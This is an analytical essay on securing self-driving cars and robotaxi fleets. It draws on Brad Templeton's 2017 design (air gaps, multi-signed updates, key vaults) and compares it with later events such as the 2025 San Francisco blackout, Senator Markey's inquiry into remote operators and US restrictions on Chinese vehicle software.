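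The car must also find its headquarters without help from third parties. Most devices look up a server by name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of numerical addresses. Someone who tampered with the directory could send cars to an impostor. The impostor couldn't produce valid signatures, but the cars would still lose contact with headquarters. Templeton wanted each car to store the addresses of enough servers that they would be very unlikely to all fail at once. The company would have to keep some servers at the same addresses for a long time, in case a car spent a year in a garage and came back with an old list.

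The remaining rule, which limits the damage if an attacker gets in anyway, is that only a very few software modules should have access to the throttle, brakes and steering. Templeton recommended an operating system with capability-based security, in which a program can use only the parts of the car for which it holds a specific permission. An intruder who took over the program that prepares the status display could not then steer the car. Companies could save some work by reviewing such harmless programs less strictly. But building on unfamiliar tools takes longer, as he said of safer programming languages in the Tom's Hardware interview. The rule also doesn't help if the intruder takes over a module that controls the steering.

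Some companies also promised to connect their cars less often. Intel's *Missteps in Securing Autonomous Vehicles* criticized a car company's chief executive for saying that his cars communicated with the outside world only when they needed to. Intel agreed that a car is safer while it's offline, but argued that this doesn't significantly reduce its chances of being attacked. That criticism is fair, because an attacker may need only one short connection. But it applies much less to Templeton's design, which relies mainly on limiting who can send data to the driving system.

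### A change of destination

Suppose a passenger on the way to the airport wants to stop at a pharmacy. The passenger enters the address on a phone, which sends it to the company's server for customers' phones. That server reduces the request to a command in an approved format, and could also check that the request comes from the person who booked the ride. It then passes the command to the headquarters server, which signs it and sends it to the car. The driving system checks the signature, plans the new route with its own software, and sends the route to the car's screen through the one-way stream.

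A malicious app on the phone could still send the passenger to the wrong address. But the app's author would have to defeat the company's servers first to get malformed data into the driving system.

Those servers can also pass on a valid command that does harm. In July 2025 a software engineer, Riley Walz, arranged for people to order 50 Waymo cars to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at once, according to Gadget Review's *Hackers Block US Road With 50 Self-Driving Cars in Cyber Attack*. They used only ordinary ride requests, although the title calls it a cyber attack. Waymo stopped all rides within two blocks for hours. Relaying requests through headquarters has an advantage here, because a central server has the data to detect that 50 cars are going to the same place and a single car doesn't.

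The relay fails if the phone or the car loses its signal. Templeton expected a car to store the locations of dead zones in its own mobile networks, avoid driving through them and never wait in one. But the passenger's phone may use a different network and lose its signal in places the car can't predict. The passenger would then use the driving system's own display, or speech if a disability made the display hard to use. These controls connect directly to the driving system, so they work even when the car is offline. They give attackers another way in, but only if they are sitting in the car.

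Someone outside the car in a dead zone can't use the backup controls or summon the car by phone. A Bluetooth link might help if the car were parked nearby, but Templeton's rules exclude it.

### Shai Machnes's objection

A reader, Shai Machnes, commented under the essay on 10 November 2017 that Templeton was "going too far". Machnes agreed that robocars shouldn't use direct V2V or V2I, and that the driving system needed its own hardware. But Machnes thought that good engineering could make a two-way link to the infotainment system safe, and that interacting with the car had to stay convenient for passengers.

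In Machnes's design, the sensors and the infotainment system each have their own network, and hardware firewalls inspect everything they send to the driving computer. That computer runs only signed software and accepts a few simple requests, such as a new destination. Passengers can then use one screen for everything, and all outside data, including software updates, can come in through the infotainment system. Machnes assumed that attackers might compromise that system, but saw no danger in this as long as the driving computer rejected anything without a valid signature.

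Templeton replied the same day that he had asked what benefit each connection would bring. He had concluded that an air gap was the best choice if the benefit was small or there was another way to get it. Miller followed a similar principle at Cruise. He told Dark Reading, "So if you don't need something, take it out," and gave Bluetooth as an example.

Machnes has the stronger case on software updates. Templeton told Tom's Hardware that companies can safely send updates over untrusted networks if several parties have signed them. An untrusted infotainment system is one more part of such a network, so it could block an update but not forge one. The Jeep attack also supports Machnes on signatures, since Miller doubted that he and Valasek would have continued their research if the gateway had verified its new software.

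The same reasoning doesn't apply to requests from passengers. In Machnes's design, a passenger can enter a destination on the infotainment screen, so headquarters doesn't sign the request. An attacker who had compromised the infotainment systems of a whole fleet could send every car a false destination in the correct format, and the firewalls would let it through. That would be enough to carry out Musk's Rhode Island prank. Machnes didn't address this problem. Firewalls can also have flaws, and in 2018 Miller and Valasek warned that gateways between a robocar's networks could be weak points, according to The Register's *Say what you will about self-driving cars* (2018).

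Templeton's reply doesn't address how much his design depends on headquarters being secure. It removes a link from each car by sending more requests through central servers, and an attacker who breaks into those servers could reach every car. He also doesn't say how large a benefit would justify a connection. A passenger on a ten-minute robotaxi ride gains little from having one screen instead of two, but someone who owns a car for ten years may care much more.

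Waymo's public statements have moved towards Machnes's approach. A month before the exchange, Waymo (2017) wrote that it isolated steering and braking from outside communication, and that nobody could get into the driving computer through the car's wireless systems. Waymo (2020) dropped that claim and described "layers of security" against unauthorized communications, including commands to control the vehicle. The new wording may describe the same design more carefully, but neither edition gives enough technical detail to tell.

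### Hacking risk and road deaths

Templeton didn't think any of these dangers justified keeping robocars off the road. He told Tom's Hardware that it would be "a major error" to do without them, because human drivers kill far more people, at least for now. He didn't want worry over hypothetical deaths to make society reject a technology that prevents "real deaths".

The strength of that argument depends on how bad an attack could be. In *How Self-Driving Cars Could Become Weapons Of Terror*, Consumer Watchdog put US road deaths at more than 30,000 a year and accepted that self-driving cars might prevent many or even most of the crashes behind them. If the cars saved 15,000 lives a year, attacks that each killed 10,000 people would have to happen three times every two years to cancel out the benefit, which seems very unlikely. But a single attack that killed a million people, as Templeton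 feared a cyberwar might, would cancel out almost 67 years of that benefit.

A small fleet couldn't cause deaths on that scale, so his argument is strongest while robocars are still few. He also recognized that an attack could cause deaths indirectly. If someone took over a whole fleet and merely showed they could make the cars crash, he said, people might go back to driving themselves.

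## Securing updates and headquarters, from the 2017 proposal to today's robotaxi fleets

A disconnected car still installs software its headquarters signs and goes where headquarters sends it. In 2017, Templeton assumed that attackers would compromise headquarters servers despite the best efforts to protect them, and that a company's programmers might include foreign intelligence agents. He wanted defences strong enough that even the chief executive couldn't compromise a car.

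### Auditors, keys and the vault

As in 2009, Templeton wanted reviewers to check every code change, this time in a system that verifies their identities so that an intruder can't approve a change under a colleague's name. Independent security auditors would then examine each update, and several would have to sign it. He suggested including consultants who don't answer to the company's executives. They would address a weakness in the 2009 scenario, where executives sign a malicious programmer's work without reading it, and could refuse to sign a harmful update that an executive wanted to release.

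Ideally, the auditors would be in "different political regimes". Templeton didn't explain why, but a government can much more easily threaten or legally compel people inside its borders than people abroad.

The signing keys need protection too. If every car accepts the same signature, anyone who steals one key can send malicious software to the entire fleet. Templeton proposed giving each car its own key and keeping all the keys in a vault. Executives would hold separate keys that only open the vault, and several of them would have to meet before it could generate a signature for each car. An update for 3,000 cars would need 3,000 signatures, each valid for only one car.

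The vault is still a single place from which someone could attack every car. But the company can log each use and require people to be there in person, which makes secret remote use much harder than with a master key. Templeton also called for careful protection of the vault's backups. The vault protects against thieves and a lone corrupt executive, but if executives open it to sign an update that contains hidden malicious code, the update will get valid signatures. Only the reviewers and auditors can catch that code.

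Templeton wanted similar separation inside the headquarters server, with the modules that receive outside data, such as traffic reports, well isolated from those that communicate with cars.

### A routine update and an urgent one

Suppose engineers improve how a car handles flashing yellow lights. After the auditors sign the update, headquarters tells the cars that it is available. Each car drives to an "update station" at a convenient time and receives the software over a short-range data link, while the company logs and monitors activity there. If someone tried to update the whole fleet by surprise, large numbers of cars would arrive at the stations together.

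These trips use energy, so Templeton suggested that only a fraction of the cars might make them and the rest could update by radio later. If 5 percent of a 3,000-car fleet went first, 150 cars would be exposed before the other 2,850. A logic bomb set for a later date would still pass through the stations undetected.

If a brake fault makes the cars unsafe to drive to a station, the fix has to go by radio, after an even stricter code review and with more signatures. Templeton gave Tom's Hardware an example in which the chief executive has to fetch a signing key from the vault in her office, and the chief technology officer and team leads do the same. Lower-risk updates might not need such senior signers if the cars had to visit a depot. He also wanted cars that update by radio to move a little and make sounds so that people would notice. For a car with a brake fault, a sound alone would be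 safer.

An attacker would have good reason to label a malicious update as urgent, since urgent updates bypass the stations. The extra signatures help guard against this, but they also make a real fix harder to send. Suppose an emergency update needs seven signatures, and each signer independently has a 90 percent chance of being available within an hour. All seven would be available only 48 percent of the time. If any five were enough, the figure would rise to 97 percent, but an attacker would have to corrupt only five people. Templeton didn't specify how many signatures to require in his 2017 proposal.

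He called the station idea a "radical trial balloon to make people think differently". It would suit robotaxis better than private cars in one way, because they return to depots anyway. But a crowd of robotaxis at a depot is normal, so it wouldn't alert anybody. The company would have to rely on its logs and on keeping intruders away from the depot's equipment.

### Open source and certification

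Templeton was less sure whether companies should publish the driving software itself. He told Tom's Hardware there was evidence that letting everyone examine code is the best way to find vulnerabilities, especially when many organizations use the code and want it secure. But attackers can examine it too. Car owners would also miss one of the main benefits of open source, because manufacturers responsible for safety would try to stop them from running modified versions. He saw a clearer case for open source in the tools programmers use to build updates.

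Templeton didn't think any regulator was yet able to run a good security certification programme, and he worried that a complicated procedure could delay important safety updates. At a minimum, he wanted each company to certify its own security rules in a document. This would be a weaker check than the independent auditors he also called for, because a company can describe good rules and then not follow them. He expected some pressure from liability, which he thought would probably fall on whoever put a hacked car on the road.

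### When security stops the cars

Templeton proposed that a private car should need a physical token before it moves, much like a car key. An owner could summon the car by phone but would have to press a button on the token to confirm. The low-level computers that control the throttle would enforce this, so hacked driving software couldn't start an empty parked car by itself. This would help prevent the 2009 scenario in which idle cars are sent to attack people.

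The protection is weaker for a robotaxi, because nobody can press a button for every trip. Templeton wanted a secured server at fleet headquarters to authorize these cars automatically, perhaps with a person on site renewing the authorization periodically. An intruder who took control of that server could authorize the movements of the entire fleet.

A system like this fails closed, meaning that it blocks an action when it can't complete a check. An owner who loses the token can't move the car, and a breakdown of a fleet's authorization server could immobilize thousands of cars. Templeton acknowledged this problem, writing that most security systems block authorized use "far too often" and that avoiding this while securing "1500kg roving robots" was the industry's great challenge.

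Templeton wanted shutdowns of a car or fleet to be very rare, because they could destroy the system's value to the public. Independent monitors would detect intrusions, and a response team would be ready to deal with them. If the main driving software became unsafe, people could drive the car themselves or with a lot of help from a separate program. The company would install that program permanently and make it hard to change or override remotely. This would keep a private car useful, but it wouldn't help a robotaxi that is empty or has no steering wheel.

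### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut showed how much a robotaxi fleet can depend on headquarters. About a third of San Francisco lost electricity, apparently because of a substation fire. It was not an attack. The outage also affected mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to go. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

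Waymo later reported that it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio can work when cars request help at different times. If 500 cars requested help at once and each answer took 15 seconds, 70 workers could clear 280 requests a minute. The last car would wait almost two minutes, and might have to wait again at the next dark traffic light.

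Templeton discussed the outage on The Driverless Digest and the next day on KQED, where he said he was surprised because he knew Waymo had teams that imagined and simulated bad situations. As far as he could piece together, the cars coped until human drivers began ignoring the rules for four-way stops, and then the cars all "phoned home to mama at the same time". He said Waymo had made a mistake in not expecting this, but thought its programmers would learn from it. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, also blamed the company's planning rather than the cars' software, calling the jam an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025).

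Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport director, was not surprised. He told KQED that the city had spent six years asking self-driving car companies what their cars would do if an earthquake knocked out both power and mobile phones. The companies had answered that the cars would stop where they were and wait for rescue. That makes Templeton's surprise harder to share, although Tumlin worried mainly about cars with no connection at all, rather than cars waiting in a queue.

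Templeton's explanation was about planning, not hacking, but the outage bears on his 2017 design. He wrote that year that a robocar's connection to headquarters wouldn't be essential. Waymo's cars could steer and brake on their own, but some still needed help from headquarters to cross a junction. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so they could decide for themselves more often. That brings them closer to Templeton's design, though they presumably still need headquarters to tell them about a power cut.

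During the outage, Waymo also directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. This was a sensible way to clear the streets, but an attacker who could give the same order might paralyse the service without changing any software or causing a crash. Templeton imagined a similar cyberwar attack, in which one country shuts down another's cars. An operator can't remove the command, because a fleet needs some way to stop in an emergency, but it can limit who gives the order and make sure that stopped cars don't block the road.

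In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that the jams showed why the "minimal risk condition", the state a self-driving car enters when it can't continue its trip, needs a minimum standard. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wanted remote assistance to be regulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

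### What remote workers can do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the workers who remotely assist their self-driving vehicles. He warned that hostile actors might physically seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). The companies' replies, including *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), give a partial view of their security.

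| Company | What remote workers can do | Security measures it described |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Follows federal and industry guidance; treats parts of its design as secret |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Certificates at both ends of the link; constant monitoring; blocks on expired commands |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Encryption; separated networks; limited staff access |
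| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Encryption; strong authentication; backup connections |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge the car, reboot systems, change destinations; drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Hardware-based login; encryption; certification to an international cybersecurity standard |
| Waymo | Give advice; move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, a tool so far used only in training | Hardware-based login; encryption; an outside audit of remote assistance |
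| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | Private wireless network; encryption; login with more than one proof of identity |

Waymo is the only one of the seven with overseas workers. About half of the roughly 70 people it has on duty are in the Philippines, and those workers don't handle the most complex emergencies. They respond when a car requests help, and the car can reject their advice. Someone who seized their workstations could therefore give bad advice to perhaps a few dozen cars at a time, and only to cars that had requested help. Markey's fear about thousands of cars doesn't fit this arrangement and would better fit an attack on the central servers.

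The car's ability to reject advice isn't a complete safeguard. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that was given incorrect information by a remote worker and then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The worker's error got past the car's checks, so a deliberate lie might too. A car can refuse to drive into an object its sensors detect, but it may have asked for help because it couldn't interpret the scene. Markey's staff also found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their workers intervene, which makes it hard to judge how much the cars depend on them.

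Tesla gives its remote workers the most control. At a Senate hearing in February, its executive Lars Moravy said that nobody outside the car could access the controls for "go, stop, steer", according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. But in late March, Tesla's reply to Markey described remote workers temporarily taking direct control. Both statements may be accurate if the car's software receives the worker's commands and passes them to the controls. Tesla wrote that the car must be stationary and its driving system must grant access before a worker can take control. These conditions protect people only as long as an attacker can't change the software that enforces them.

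Tesla allows remote control, and Waymo has built its 2 mph tool, so that staff can move stranded cars. Templeton's fallback was a separate program inside the car. Remote control can work when nobody is aboard, but it gives headquarters another power that an intruder could abuse.

### How operators update their fleets

The companies have published much less about updates. In the seven replies, no company explained who approves new driving software, how many people sign it or whether cars receive it by radio or at a depot. Markey had asked only about remote assistance, so the omission isn't evasive. Waymo announced "fleet-wide updates" within days of the San Francisco blackout but didn't say how it would deliver them. That speed is hard to reconcile with a slow rollout through update stations, unless the changes were small or Waymo treated them as urgent.

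Templeton told Tom's Hardware that no self-driving team he knew of had published its security architecture. The 2026 replies go somewhat further by naming particular protections, but they don't describe the architecture as a whole. Nuro argued that publishing the details Markey wanted could create vulnerabilities. That concern has some merit, but a company could disclose how many independent people must approve an update without revealing their names or keys.

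Waymo's outside audit also differs from the auditing that Templeton proposed. The certification company TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, including several days at one of its centres. Waymo wrote that the review covered cybersecurity. Templeton wanted outsiders to inspect and sign each software update, so that malicious code would need their approval. An audit of one programme can reveal bad practices, but it doesn't let the auditor block later updates.

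### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

By January 2025, the US government was also treating a hostile state's control of cars as a practical risk. The Commerce Department announced restrictions on Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles, warning that access to it could let foreign adversaries collect sensitive data and "remotely manipulate vehicles". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) gives 17 March 2025 as the rule's effective date. The software bans start with model year 2027 and the hardware bans with model year 2030.

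The software bans cover self-driving programs and the systems that connect a car to the outside world, and the hardware bans cover communications equipment such as mobile and Bluetooth modules. Importers and manufacturers must certify their own compliance in annual declarations, which concern where the technology comes from rather than how well a company secures it. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it strongly supported the rule.

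The government and Templeton were worried about similar attackers. In CSIS's *Connected Cars and Spying*, the think tank connected the proposed rule to Chinese efforts to place malicious software in American infrastructure before a possible war. Chris Miller (2026), in *Taking a Bigger Byte*, testimony to a congressional commission, added that Chinese cars were still rare in the United States but Chinese components had surged into its supply chains. (This Miller is a Tufts University professor, not the Jeep hacker.)

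But the rule leaves open several routes that Templeton described. A foreign agency could still bribe an American programmer, plant a spy on a software team or break into an American company's servers. The hardware ban also doesn't cover radar, the component in his example of a compromised supplier. His defences assume that a trusted company may produce bad software, so they apply whatever country it comes from. The rule does reduce the danger that a government could legally compel a supplier in its own country to help with an attack. Auditors might never find code that such a supplier had hidden well.

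The restrictions also have an economic cost. An opinion article from Harvard Kennedy School (2024) accepted some of the cybersecurity concerns as legitimate, but warned about the effects of combining an import ban with a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars.

The 2025 rule applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so it doesn't cover heavy driverless trucks like Aurora's. The Commerce Department said it would write a separate rule for commercial vehicles. A fully loaded American truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 24 times as much as the 1,500-kilogram robots that worried Templeton.
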